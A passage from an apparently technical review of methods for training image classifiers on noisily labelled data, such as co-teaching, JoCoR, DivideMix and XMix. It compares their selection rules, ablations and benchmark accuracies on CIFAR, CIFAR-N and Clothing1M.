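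Two later papers drop more examples than the estimated noise rate implies. For realistic noise, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, let the drop rate keep rising slowly after epoch 10, towards 2τ, because estimates of the noise rate are often inaccurate. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise*, dropped 20% of the examples on ANIMAL-10N, where only about 8% of labels are wrong. Instead of increasing the drop rate gradually, they trained normally until convergence and then fine-tuned with co-teaching, which they found more stable. This raised accuracy from 79.4% to 82.2%, though the second figure is for the two networks' combined predictions, and combining networks often improves accuracy by itself.

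### How pure the selected examples were

To check whether co-teaching finds correct labels, Han and colleagues measured label precision, the share of selected examples whose labels are correct. In the batch above, it is 5/6 for A and 6/6 for B. On MNIST, co-teaching and self-paced MentorNet both had much higher label precision than random selection would. The two methods were about equally precise with symmetric noise, but co-teaching was more precise with 45% pair noise. Co-teaching was also more precise on CIFAR-10.

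Accuracy follows a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, co-teaching beat self-paced MentorNet by less than three points with symmetric noise, but by more than 14 with pair noise (72.6% against 58.1%). Yu and colleagues later replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images with pictures from other datasets, for which none of the available labels was correct. The two methods then scored within half a point of each other, and both did far better than ordinary training. A single network can therefore select its own data well under some kinds of noise. The second network helps most when many wrong labels point to the same class, because those errors are easier to mistake for a real pattern.

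Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, report how many wrong labels remain after small-loss selection. They kept 60% of a CIFAR-10 training set with 40% noise. Of the selected examples, 10.4% were still mislabelled with symmetric noise, 10.9% with pair noise and 11.1% with instance-dependent noise. Selection removed most of the errors, but it also discarded about a tenth of the correctly labelled examples, since it kept only as many examples as had correct labels to begin with. The rejected images could still be useful without their labels, and DivideMix treats them as unlabelled data.

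### Disagreement and agreement

Yu and colleagues found that co-teaching's two networks become more alike during training. This is expected, since they train on largely the same examples. In the batch of eight, each network trains on six pictures, five of which are the same for both. Once the networks rank examples the same way, exchanging selections has no effect, and co-teaching becomes equivalent to a single network choosing its own data.

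Their solution, Co-teaching+, uses a rule from an earlier method called Decoupling, which trains two networks only on examples for which they predict different classes. Decoupling ignores the given labels when choosing examples, so it cannot avoid wrong ones. Han and colleagues found that the examples it selected were no more likely to be correctly labelled than those in the full training set. Co-teaching+ keeps the examples on which the networks disagree, then applies co-teaching's small-loss exchange to them.

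Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, take the opposite approach. Their method, JoCoR, trains both networks on a joint loss that rewards agreement:

ℓ = (1 − λ)(CE_A + CE_B) + λ[KL(p_A‖p_B) + KL(p_B‖p_A)]

CE_A and CE_B are the two networks' cross-entropies with the given label, and the second bracket measures how far apart their predictions are. JoCoR selects the examples with the lowest joint loss and trains both networks on them. The idea is that two different networks are unlikely to agree on a wrong label.

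For picture 6, suppose A predicts (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) for cat, dog and truck, and B predicts (0.41, 0.39, 0.20). For picture 7, suppose they predict (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.12, 0.80, 0.08). With λ = 0.5, the joint losses are 1.45 and 1.78, so JoCoR keeps picture 6 and drops pictures 7 and 8. The methods would train on these pictures:

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Each network selects for itself | 1–5, 7 | 1–6 |
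| Co-teaching | 1–6 | 1–5, 7 |
| Decoupling | 6, 7 | 6, 7 |
| Co-teaching+ | 6, 7 | 6, 7 |
| JoCoR | 1–6 | 1–6 |

Co-teaching+ keeps both pictures here because three quarters of two is 1.5, which rounds up to two. In a larger batch, its loss filter would remove some of the mislabelled examples. But as this example shows, selecting by disagreement risks leaving few examples, with a larger share of them mislabelled.

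Both risks appear in the results. On MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, Wei, Feng and colleagues measured 89.8% accuracy for co-teaching, 95.8% for Co-teaching+ and 96.6% for JoCoR. At 80% noise, co-teaching fell to 79.7% and JoCoR to 84.9%, but Co-teaching+ fell to 58.9% and varied widely. They attribute the Co-teaching+ result to the small number of examples that pass both of its filters. On Clothing1M, which has real label errors, Chen and colleagues list 59.3% for Co-teaching+, below both co-teaching (69.2%) and ordinary training (67.2%). JoCoR reached 70.3%. In Yu and colleagues' own tests, Co-teaching+ was slightly worse than co-teaching on one dataset, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with 45% pair noise.

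JoCoR trains its networks to be similar and does better than co-teaching, so keeping the networks different isn't essential. Disagreement is useful when it directs training towards informative examples and enough of those are correctly labelled. Agreement is safer under heavy or realistic noise, where most disagreements may involve wrong labels. However, the JoCoR results come from the paper that proposed the method. Agreement also doesn't protect against a mistake that both networks make.

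### Hard examples and rare classes

A high loss can mean that the label is wrong or the example is difficult. *Self-Filtering* (2022) points out that correctly labelled examples near the boundary between two classes tend to have large losses, so small-loss selection discards them. These examples would often teach the network where the boundary lies.

In *Radial-Angular Geometry for Reliable Update Diagnosis in Noisy-Label Learning*, Peng, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether loss can separate mislabelled examples from hard but correctly labelled ones. After a warm-up, they compared the mislabelled examples with the 20% of correctly labelled examples that had the highest losses. A random mislabelled example had a higher loss than a random hard one only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. The hard examples were chosen for their high losses, so the result does not mean that loss is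 useless in general, but a stricter or looser threshold would not help separate these two groups.

Other signals can separate these examples better. Peng and colleagues got 82.3% in the same test by using the size of the gradient in the network's last layer, which depends on the image's internal features as well as on the prediction error. Self-Filtering uses fluctuations in the network's past predictions for an example, and *Late Stopping* (2023) uses the number of epochs before the network first predicts the given label consistently. Even so, Peng and colleagues found that four recent methods wrongly flagged 25–34% of the hard, correctly labelled examples on CIFAR-10. With only a fifth of the training data, this rose to 51–60%.

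The timing of the warm-up matters here too, as *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) points out.

Examples from rare classes are especially likely to be dropped because the network has few of them to learn from. If a class makes up 2% of the data and its examples have the highest losses, a 25% drop rate can remove the class entirely. The network then gets no training on those examples, so their losses stay high and the method keeps dropping them.

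*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) changes co-teaching's selection rule for a related reason. Astronomers find supernovae and other short-lived events, called transients, by subtracting an older image of the sky from a new one, but most of the resulting detections are artefacts. The researchers trained a classifier to separate transients from artefacts without hand-labelled training data. They inserted simulated supernovae into telescope images and gave the label "transient" to the 51,550 that their software detected. They labelled all 43,607 detections from the unaltered images "bogus", although a few were real transients.

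Almost all the wrong labels are therefore in the "bogus" class. Standard co-teaching ranks the whole batch together, so it may reject unusual transients whose labels are right. The researchers instead ranked each class separately, dropping 5% of the "bogus" examples and only 1% of the "transient" ones. To test higher noise levels, they relabelled some simulated transients as "bogus" and raised the drop rate for that class to match. Recall is the share of real supernova detections that the classifier recognized:

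| Wrong labels added to "bogus" class | Accuracy, standard (%) | Accuracy, class by class (%) | Supernova recall, standard (%) | Supernova recall, class by class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| 15% | 89.9 | 88.3 | 92.0 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 89.4 | 89.1 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| 35% | 83.1 | 87.1 | 80.7 | 81.2 |

Selecting class by class is clearly better only at the highest noise level. At 15% noise it missed more supernovae than standard co-teaching, which is the error it was meant to prevent. The comparison at 35% is also not quite fair. The added errors were confined to one class, so only about 18% of all the training labels were corrupted, but the standard version dropped 36% of each batch. The class-by-class version dropped about 18% overall, so some of its four-point advantage may come from a better drop rate. The two training classes were also about equally large,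 so the experiment tests uneven noise more directly than it tests rarity.

Selecting examples class by class guarantees that some examples of every class remain, but it requires an estimate of the noise rate in each class, which is harder to get than a single overall rate. Sun and colleagues avoid fixed rates by using a separate threshold for each class that adjusts during training.

### Wrong labels that look clean

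Small-loss selection also fails when a wrong label has a low loss from the start. Yuan and colleagues call these mislabelled easy examples. One is a photo of an airplane against a large expanse of sea, labelled "ship". A network learns early that ships appear on water, so the wrong label fits a pattern that is correct for most ships.

To measure the damage, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise and recorded when it first predicted each example's given label in two consecutive epochs. They then divided the 20,000 mislabelled examples into five groups of 4,000, from the earliest learned to the latest. They added each group separately to the 30,000 correctly labelled examples and trained a network from scratch on each resulting set. About 12% of the labels in every set were wrong, but the earliest-learned errors lowered test accuracy the most. They also estimated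 how much each example raised the loss on clean validation data, and the average was 4.96 for the earliest group and 3.01 for the latest.

The reason is that the network represents many of the mislabelled easy examples as closer to the centre of their wrong class than to the centre of their true one. In a run with 20% noise, this was true of 53.8% of them, compared with 5.4% of the other mislabelled examples.

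A second network does little to prevent this. Co-teaching filters out mistakes that differ between the networks because of their random starting weights, but both networks can pick up the same misleading background. In support of this, Yuan and colleagues found that a network first trained only on the correct labels still learned the earliest group of errors much faster than the other errors.

Selecting by training history does not solve the problem either. With symmetric noise, choosing the examples that the network learned earliest left 4.6% wrong labels, less than half as many as small-loss selection did. With instance-dependent noise, it left 12.5%, slightly more than small-loss selection did.

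Yuan and colleagues' solution, Early Cutting, uses a later version of the network to recheck the examples learned early. It removes an example if three things are true:

- Its loss on the given label is among the highest 10%.
- The network's confidence in its top class is among the highest 20%.
- The loss is among the 20% least sensitive to small changes in the image.

For such an example, the network learned the given label early but now confidently predicts a different one. Most methods would rely less on the later network because it has begun to overfit, but it has also learned finer distinctions than "ships appear on water".

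With 40% instance-dependent noise, Early Cutting removed 300 additional examples, 91% of them mislabelled. The share of wrong labels in the selection fell only from 12.5% to 12.1%, but test accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.3%. The small-loss selection had a lower share of wrong labels, 11.1%, but gave only 82.9% accuracy. Label precision is therefore an incomplete measure of a selection, because some wrong labels do much more harm than others. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when classes are very unequal in size, Early Cutting may also remove correctly labelled examples from small classes, because they can look like mislabelled easy ones.

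## DivideMix: treating suspect examples as unlabelled

Small-loss selection discards the examples it rejects, even though a picture of a dog labelled "cat" is still a usable image. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) proposed discarding only the doubtful label and keeping the image. This turns the problem into semi-supervised learning, which trains a network on labelled and unlabelled examples together. DivideMix uses the training losses to choose which examples to treat as labelled, and repeats the division at every epoch.

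### The procedure

DivideMix trains two networks, A and B, which start from different random weights as in co-teaching.

1. **Warm-up.** Both networks train on all the given labels with ordinary cross-entropy, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100.
2. **Mixture.** At the start of each later epoch, each network computes the loss of every training example on its given label. The algorithm fits a mixture of two Gaussian curves to each network's losses. An example's clean probability w is the probability that its loss came from the curve with the lower mean.
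3. **Split.** Examples with w of at least τ, usually 0.5, keep their labels and form the labelled set. The others lose their labels and form the unlabelled set.
4. **Exchange.** A trains on the split computed from B's losses, and B trains on the split computed from A's. The networks take turns, and each stays fixed while the other trains.
5. **Refinement.** The network in training makes predictions for two randomly altered copies (augmentations) of each labelled image. With p as their average and y as the given label, the refined label is w y + (1 − w) p.
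6. **Joint guessing.** For each unlabelled image, the algorithm averages four predictions, one from each network for each of two augmentations.
7. **Sharpening.** The algorithm raises every probability in the refined and guessed labels to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. With T = 0.5, this means squaring them.
8. **Mixing and update.** The algorithm blends the images and their targets in pairs, and the network takes a training step on a loss with three parts.

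At test time, DivideMix averages the predictions of the two networks.

The exchange in step 4 guards against confirmation bias, as in co-teaching. The two networks differ more than they do in co-teaching because each has its own split, targets and batch order.

Arazo and colleagues had used a beta mixture instead of the Gaussian one. Li and colleagues found that the beta mixture tended to produce flat curves and failed with asymmetric noise. But with 80% symmetric noise, Arazo and colleagues had found that it separated right from wrong labels better than the Gaussian one, so the better choice may depend on the kind of noise.

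### One image, from loss to target

Suppose network A is being trained and an image has class 1 as its given label. Network B's losses, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, form two groups. The lower group has 60% of the losses, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the higher group has the other 40%, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If B's loss on the image is 0.365, the probability that the label is clean is about 0.6, so the image goes into A's labelled set.

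A's average prediction for the image is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), which favours class 2. Refinement gives

0.6 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.4 × (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) = (0.68, 0.28, 0.04)

Squaring these numbers gives 0.4624, 0.0784 and 0.0016, and dividing by their sum gives a final target of about (0.853, 0.145, 0.003).

The refinement formula is soft bootstrapping with a separate weight for each example on the network's own prediction, α = 1 − w, which is 0.4 here. Arazo and colleagues used the same formula in their soft version. DivideMix also takes the weight from the other network, averages the prediction over augmentations, and sharpens the refined label.

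Sharpening favours whichever class has the highest probability after refinement, which in this example is the given label, not the network's choice. With the targets held constant, the gradient on the three logits is (−0.48, 0.42, 0.06) with the refined label and (−0.65, 0.56, 0.10) after sharpening. Plain cross-entropy would give (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1), so sharpening undoes about half of the reduction in the gradient from refinement.

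When the threshold is 0.5, every example in the labelled set gives its label a weight of at least one half, so refinement can never make another class more probable than the given one. Another class can become more probable than a wrong label only if the example moves to the unlabelled set. Suppose B's loss had been 0.40 instead of 0.365. The clean probability would be 0.4, and the algorithm would discard the label. If B predicted (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the joint guess would be (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), or about (0.20, 0.78, 0.02) after sharpening. A small difference in loss can therefore reverse the target, whereas in Arazo and colleagues' method the weight changes smoothly with the loss.

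### MixMatch and the three-part loss

Step 8 comes from MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that Berthelot and colleagues introduced in 2019. MixMatch combines three ideas:

- Consistency regularization trains a network to make the same prediction for different augmentations of an image.
- Entropy minimization, here through sharpening, makes the targets for unlabelled images more confident.
- Mixup trains the network on blends of examples.

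The original method treats the labels in the labelled set as correct and uses one network to guess the missing ones. Li and colleagues added label refinement and joint guessing.

To form a blend, the algorithm pairs each image with a random partner from the two sets combined. It draws δ from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 4 and blends the images and their targets as in mixup, but always gives the first image the larger of the two shares, δ or 1 − δ. On average, the first image makes up about 64% of the blend. A blend can therefore count as labelled or unlabelled according to its first image, which determines the loss that applies to it:

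L = L_X + λu L_U + λr L_reg

L_X is the average cross-entropy on the labelled blends. L_U is the average squared error on the unlabelled blends, Σₖ (tₖ − pₖ)². Squared error cannot exceed 2, whereas cross-entropy is unbounded, so a badly wrong guess affects training less. L_reg is Tanaka and colleagues' class-prior term with equal class shares, and its weight λr is 1.

Li and colleagues chose λu from 0, 25, 50 and 150 using a small validation set:

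| Value of λu | 20% symmetric | 50% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 90% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 150 | 150 | 150 | – |

The weight is larger when there are more wrong labels or more classes. When it is zero, the unlabelled images have no separate loss, but they still affect training because some labelled images are blended with them. Li and colleagues also used a weight of zero for Clothing1M and WebVision, their two datasets with real label errors. For these datasets they set the beta parameters to 0.5, which raises the first image's average share to about 82%. The unlabelled images therefore have much less influence in these experiments than the method's description suggests.

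### A penalty on confidence during warm-up

Ordinary warm-up works with symmetric noise but can fail with asymmetric noise. When many trucks have the label "automobile", the network quickly learns the wrong labels and becomes overconfident. After 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, most of the scaled losses were close to zero, so the mixture model could not easily separate clean examples from mislabelled ones.

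Li and colleagues therefore subtract the entropy of the prediction from the cross-entropy during warm-up. This penalizes confident predictions and spreads the losses out more evenly. After ten more epochs with the full method, correctly labelled examples had much lower losses, while most of the wrongly labelled ones still had higher losses.

The penalty can keep the losses of right and wrong labels apart only until the network has fitted all of them, so the warm-up must still be short. For ten classes, the penalized loss on a single example is lowest when the given label has a probability of about 0.48. A fully fitted label then has a cross-entropy of about 0.74 instead of zero, whether the label is right or wrong.

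Soft bootstrapping adds an entropy term to the loss, which rewards confidence, while this penalty subtracts one. Both can be useful because the network becomes confident for different reasons at each stage. During warm-up, it does so mainly by fitting the given labels, including the wrong ones, which hides the difference in loss that the split depends on. The split then removes many of the wrong labels, and the networks' own predictions provide the targets for the unlabelled images. Sharpening these targets pushes the network to assign each image clearly to one class, which helps if the classes form well-separated groups, as Grandvalet and Bengio assumed. Sharpening also reinforces wrong guesses, so rewarding confidence too early would be harmful.

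### Which parts matter

Li and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured test accuracy over the last ten epochs:

| Version | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 80% | CIFAR-100, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.4 | 92.9 | 75.4 | 92.1 | 59.6 | 31.0 |
| Two networks in training, one at test | 93.7 | 92.4 | 74.2 | 91.4 | 57.6 | 29.2 |
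| One network throughout | 93.3 | 92.2 | 73.2 | 90.6 | 56.3 | 27.2 |
| No label refinement | 94.2 | 92.7 | 73.0 | 86.3 | 58.2 | 26.3 |
| No augmentation | 93.5 | 91.8 | 73.0 | 88.4 | 58.0 | 26.4 |
| One network, original MixMatch | 92.3 | 89.1 | 68.6 | 85.2 | 53.9 | 23.7 |

Training a second network to prevent confirmation bias adds only 0.2 to 2.0 points, the difference between the second and third rows, which both use a single network at test time. Averaging the two networks' predictions at test time adds another 0.5 to 2.0 points, so about half of the benefit of having two networks comes from ordinary ensembling.

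Label refinement makes almost no difference at moderate symmetric noise but adds nearly six points with asymmetric noise. This is probably because examples mislabelled as a similar class often have low losses and end up in the labelled set, where only refinement weakens the wrong labels. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for why refinement helps at high noise rates. They also describe sharpening as essential but give no figure.

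The method in the last row simply combines existing techniques: one network divides its own data and then trains with MixMatch. On CIFAR-10 it scores within half a point of Arazo and colleagues' mixup and per-example bootstrapping at 50% and 90% symmetric noise, and 2.5 points higher at 80%. Discarding the doubtful labels therefore brings a clear gain only at 80% noise. The rest of DivideMix's advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from refinement, joint guessing, augmentation and the second network.

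None of these versions drops the suspect images, so the table does not measure the value of keeping them. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) comes closer to measuring it. It uses CIFAR-10 with label errors concentrated on high-loss examples, which suits DivideMix's criterion. Training only on the examples that the Gaussian mixture rated most likely to be clean gave 77.4% accuracy, although this subset contained almost no wrong labels. Full DivideMix reached 84.8%. The two versions differ in more than the use of unlabelled images, but the gap suggests that keeping only the examples most likely to be clean discards a lot of useful data.

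### Settings and cost

For the CIFAR experiments, Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network for 300 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.02 that dropped tenfold halfway through. They describe λu as the only setting they tuned for each experiment, but they also raised the threshold τ to 0.6 at 90% noise and designed the confidence penalty for asymmetric noise. Someone applying the method to new data therefore needs at least a rough idea of the amount and type of noise.

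Training with DivideMix on CIFAR-10 took 5.2 hours on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, compared with 4.3 hours for Co-teaching+ and 6.0 for PENCIL. Within each epoch, dividing the data took 17.2 seconds, preparing the targets took 16.0 seconds, and the training steps took 12.5 seconds. The division is slow because both networks need an extra pass through the data.

A shorter run of DivideMix may be good enough. In the Rank-Variance experiments, full DivideMix took 4.8 times as long as an importance-sampling method, which trains more often on examples it scores as useful. Cutting DivideMix's running time to about a fifth lowered its accuracy only from 84.8% to 83.7%.

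### XMix: adding neighbours to the loss

Many later methods keep DivideMix's overall structure but change how it selects or represents examples. C2D, which Li and Zhu list among several such extensions, starts from a network that has already learned image features without labels, so wrong labels cannot distort those features. If pictures with similar features usually belong to the same class, a picture's neighbours provide evidence about its label that does not depend on the classifier's loss.

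Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *XMix*, use this evidence alongside the loss. They extract features with DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million unlabelled images, after fine-tuning it on the target dataset. They then find each image's ten nearest neighbours and use them for three purposes:

- **Estimating the noise rate.** The more often neighbours share a given label, the fewer labels are probably wrong. The estimate determines the selection threshold.
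- **Extending the labelled set.** XMix fits a Gaussian mixture to the losses of each class separately. When it selects an example, it also selects any neighbours with the same given label. For the class with the fewest selected examples, it searches twenty neighbours.
- **Guessing missing labels.** The target for an unlabelled image combines the predictions for its neighbours, with double weight on neighbours from the labelled set.

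The noise estimate needs a correction because both labels in a pair can be wrong. Suppose half the labels on CIFAR-10 are random draws from all ten classes, so 55% of labels are correct. Two pictures of the same class then share a label 0.55² + 0.45²/9 = 32.5% of the time. Treating this as the share of correct labels would give a noise rate of 75% instead of 50%. Li, Lu and colleagues fit a correction to simulated noise on CIFAR-10 and apply it to other datasets. They intend it only to distinguish broad levels, such as moderate and extreme noise.

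They also report each method's label precision on CIFAR-10, along with its recall, which here is the share of all correct labels that the method selects:

| Symmetric noise | DivideMix precision (%) | XMix precision (%) | DivideMix recall (%) | XMix recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.3 | 98.6 | 84.5 | 99.9 |
| 50% | 94.9 | 87.4 | 85.3 | 99.9 |
| 80% | 80.3 | 65.8 | 52.7 | 95.7 |
| 90% | 38.6 | 25.6 | 77.0 | 99.2 |

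At 90% noise, most labels in DivideMix's labelled set are wrong. XMix's set has an even larger share of wrong labels, yet accuracy rises from 76.0% to 91.2%. If the replacement labels came from all ten classes, 19% of the labels were correct before training, and XMix selected about three quarters of the whole dataset. Cleaner labels therefore can't explain the improvement. Better balance between classes may explain it, since DivideMix selected very few examples of some classes. Or errors spread evenly over the wrong classes may do less harm than errors the network has already learned as a pattern.

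At 90% noise, XMix's accuracy falls to 82.3% without the extended and balanced selection, but only to 90.1% without the neighbour-based guesses. At 20% noise, the complete method is 0.3 points better than DivideMix. The comparison also favours XMix because its feature extractor, DINOv2, learned from a large collection of outside images. With SimCLR as the feature extractor instead, accuracy at 90% noise was 87.2%, so the choice of features explains some of the gain but not all of it.

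### Replacing the loss altogether

Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2024), in *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels*, use neighbours without any loss or classifier training. Their method, WANN, also uses DINOv2 features. For each training image, it tries odd neighbourhood sizes from 11 to 51 and finds the smallest at which a majority vote gives the image's own label. The label's reliability is one divided by that size, or 1/51 if no size works.

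To classify a new image, WANN finds the nearest training image and uses the neighbourhood size recorded for it. The training images in that neighbourhood then vote, weighted by their reliability. A label that its neighbours never support still has 11/51, or about 22%, of the weight of a fully supported one, so WANN reduces the influence of suspect labels without discarding them.

WANN reached 97.2% accuracy on the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, about 40% of which are wrong. A single linear layer on the same pretrained features reached 93.2% with ordinary cross-entropy and 97.7% with Early-Learning Regularization. Li, Lu and colleagues list 92.6% on the same labels for DivideMix, which trains its networks from scratch. Good pretrained features can therefore matter more than the method for handling noise.

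WANN's advantage was clearer on a small set of skin-lesion images, which are unlike most of the images DINOv2 was trained on. With 40% instance-dependent noise, WANN reached 67.5%, while none of the linear layers exceeded 60.6%. But with clean labels it scored 73.1%, almost six points below the linear layer with cross-entropy.

In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) keep a trained classifier but select examples by agreement instead of loss. They train three small classifiers together on features from a frozen extractor. The first, a linear layer, trains on every example. The second trains only on examples whose given label matches the first's prediction, and the third only on those whose given label matches the second's. The number of selected examples adjusts automatically, so the method needs no estimate of the noise rate.

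They argue for abandoning the loss because the loss distributions of correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53–61% on skin-lesion images. But in their own comparison, low loss selected correct labels more often than agreement with the prediction did. When both criteria selected 39% of the examples under 40% symmetric noise, 95.2% of the low-loss labels were correct, compared with 82.2% of the labels that matched the prediction. With 40% asymmetric noise, the figures were 82.2% and 79.2%. Large overlap makes it hard to classify every example, but the labels with the lowest losses can still be mostly correct.

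DivideMix itself had mixed results on these features. With 40% symmetric noise, its accuracy averaged over the classes was 49.7%, compared with 45.4% for cross-entropy and 51.9% for the agreement method. With 40% asymmetric noise, it was 52.1%, below both cross-entropy (53.6%) and the agreement method (56.7%).

### Images that belong to no class

DivideMix gives every unlabelled image a target spread over the available classes. This suits web data poorly, because many mislabelled web images show none of the classes. Sun and colleagues compared methods on three collections of web images, of aircraft, birds and cars. DivideMix averaged 80.38% accuracy and co-teaching 80.39%, so keeping the suspect images gave no overall benefit. On the bird images, DivideMix scored more than two points lower than co-teaching.

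The Jo-SNC method divides the suspect images into two groups. If the network makes similar predictions for two augmentations of an image, Jo-SNC assumes that the image belongs to one of the classes and trains on a pseudo-label that emphasizes the most probable classes. If the predictions differ strongly, it assumes that the image belongs to none of the classes and trains the network only to lower the probability of the least likely one. This probability is usually close to zero already, so such images have little effect on training.

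Jo-SNC also avoids DivideMix's extra pass through the data. It replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between prediction and label on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. The method can therefore compare each example with a threshold for its class as soon as the example appears in a batch. It also accepts an example that misses the threshold if its ten nearest neighbours all have the same label and meet the threshold on average. It finds these neighbours using features that the network learns during training, so it needs no separate feature extractor. Jo-SNC averaged 87.1% on the three web collections, but this figure reflects all of its changes, including several additional consistency losses.

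## How the methods scored on noisy benchmarks

Papers on noisy labels mostly report results on the same few image datasets. With heavy artificial noise, the later methods score much higher than training without correction. With real label errors the improvement is usually much smaller, and on some medical images these methods score lower than training without correction.

### The datasets

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Source of the errors | Wrong labels |
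|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 50,000 each | 10, 100 | Added by the experimenter | Chosen, usually 20–90% |
| CIFAR-10N, CIFAR-100N | 50,000 each | 10, 100 | Crowd workers | 9–40%, about 40% |
| Clothing1M | 1 million | 14 | Sellers' descriptions | About 38.5% |
| Mini-WebVision | About 66,000 | 50 | Web image search | About 20% |

The CIFAR datasets have trusted original labels, so researchers can count how many errors a method finds. The two crowd-labelled versions are called CIFAR-N. Clothing1M comes with separate checked labels for 14,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. Mini-WebVision is a subset of WebVision whose 50 classes come from ImageNet, so researchers often test on ImageNet images as well.

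### Scores from 2014 to 2020, and the best since

The table gives accuracy in percent, measured at the end of training where the papers report that figure. The first four columns are for CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, and the fifth is for CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise. All rows but the last are historical.

| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 40% asymmetric | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
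| Cross-entropy | 82.7 | 57.9 | 26.1 | 16.8 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| Bootstrapping, fixed weight (2014) | 82.9 | 58.4 | 26.8 | 17.0 | – | – |
| Joint optimization (2018) | – | 89.8 | – | 58.3 | 88.4 | 72.2 |
| Co-teaching (2018) | 82.3 | 74.0 | – | – | – | 69.2 |
| Co-teaching+ (2019) | 88.2 | 84.1 | 45.5 | 30.1 | – | – |
| Per-example (dynamic) bootstrapping with mixup (2019) | 93.8 | 91.9 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 71.0 |
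| DivideMix (2020) | 95.7 | 94.4 | 92.9 | 75.4 | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Best found from 2025–2026 | – | – | – | 91.2 | – | 75.1 |

Most of these figures come from the comparison that Li and colleagues published with DivideMix. Tanaka and colleagues reported the joint-optimization figures for symmetric noise themselves. Co-teaching's CIFAR-10 scores come from its original experiments, and its Clothing1M score is the one Chen and colleagues list. In the last row, the CIFAR-10 result is from XMix and the Clothing1M result is from IDO, Zhang and colleagues' method, which counts how often a network disagrees with each label.

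Bootstrapping with a fixed weight never beats cross-entropy by more than 0.7 points. DivideMix beats cross-entropy by almost 67 points at 80% symmetric noise, but by less than six on Clothing1M. Since 2020, the best score has risen by about 16 points at 90% noise but by only 0.3 on Clothing1M, and IDO needed a larger network to achieve that 0.3-point gain.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the type of noise. Per-example bootstrapping scores higher than joint optimization under symmetric noise, but lower under asymmetric noise and on Clothing1M. For these two methods, at least, results under asymmetric noise better predicted the ranking on real data.

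The row for per-example bootstrapping flatters it a little, because it combines two versions and takes the better one at each noise rate.

### Best epoch and final epoch

Most papers report two accuracies. The "best" figure is the highest test accuracy at any epoch, and the "last" or final figure describes the end of training. For Li and colleagues, the final figure is an average over the last ten epochs. The choice makes little difference to DivideMix, which hardly declines, but a very large one to cross-entropy:

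| Symmetric noise | Cross-entropy, best / final | DivideMix, best / final | DivideMix's lead, best / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 86.8 / 82.7 | 96.1 / 95.7 | 9.3 / 13.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 79.4 / 57.9 | 94.6 / 94.4 | 15.2 / 36.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 62.9 / 26.1 | 93.2 / 92.9 | 30.3 / 66.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 46.7 / 37.3 | 74.6 / 74.2 | 27.9 / 36.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 19.9 / 8.8 | 60.2 / 59.6 | 40.3 / 50.8 |

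On CIFAR-10 at 50% and 80% noise, more than half of DivideMix's final lead over ordinary training comes from not memorizing wrong labels late in training. Stopping ordinary training at the right epoch would achieve that part of the gain. The lead at the best epoch is therefore the fairer measure of what DivideMix adds to early learning, and it is still large.

Both figures differ somewhat from what a user would get. The best epoch is chosen using the test labels, which a user does not have. The final-epoch figure applies only if the user trains to the end without checking anything, which is needlessly careless.

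### Why scores from different papers rarely match

One reason is that papers define symmetric noise in two ways. Some redraw a given share of the labels at random from all classes, which leaves a few correct by chance, while others make that whole share wrong. When Li and colleagues switched from the first definition to the second at 80% noise, DivideMix's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.2% to 79.8%. On CIFAR-100 it fell only from 60.2% to 60.0%, because a random draw from 100 classes rarely picks the true one. In the large table, Co-teaching's 74.0% was measured with 50% of labels wrong, whereas the other methods in that column were tested with about 45% wrong.

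The network matters even more. These are three papers' results for ordinary training on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise:

| Paper | Network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 7 layers | 35.1 |
| Li and colleagues | 18-layer residual network | 61.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretrained 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) | 75.5 |

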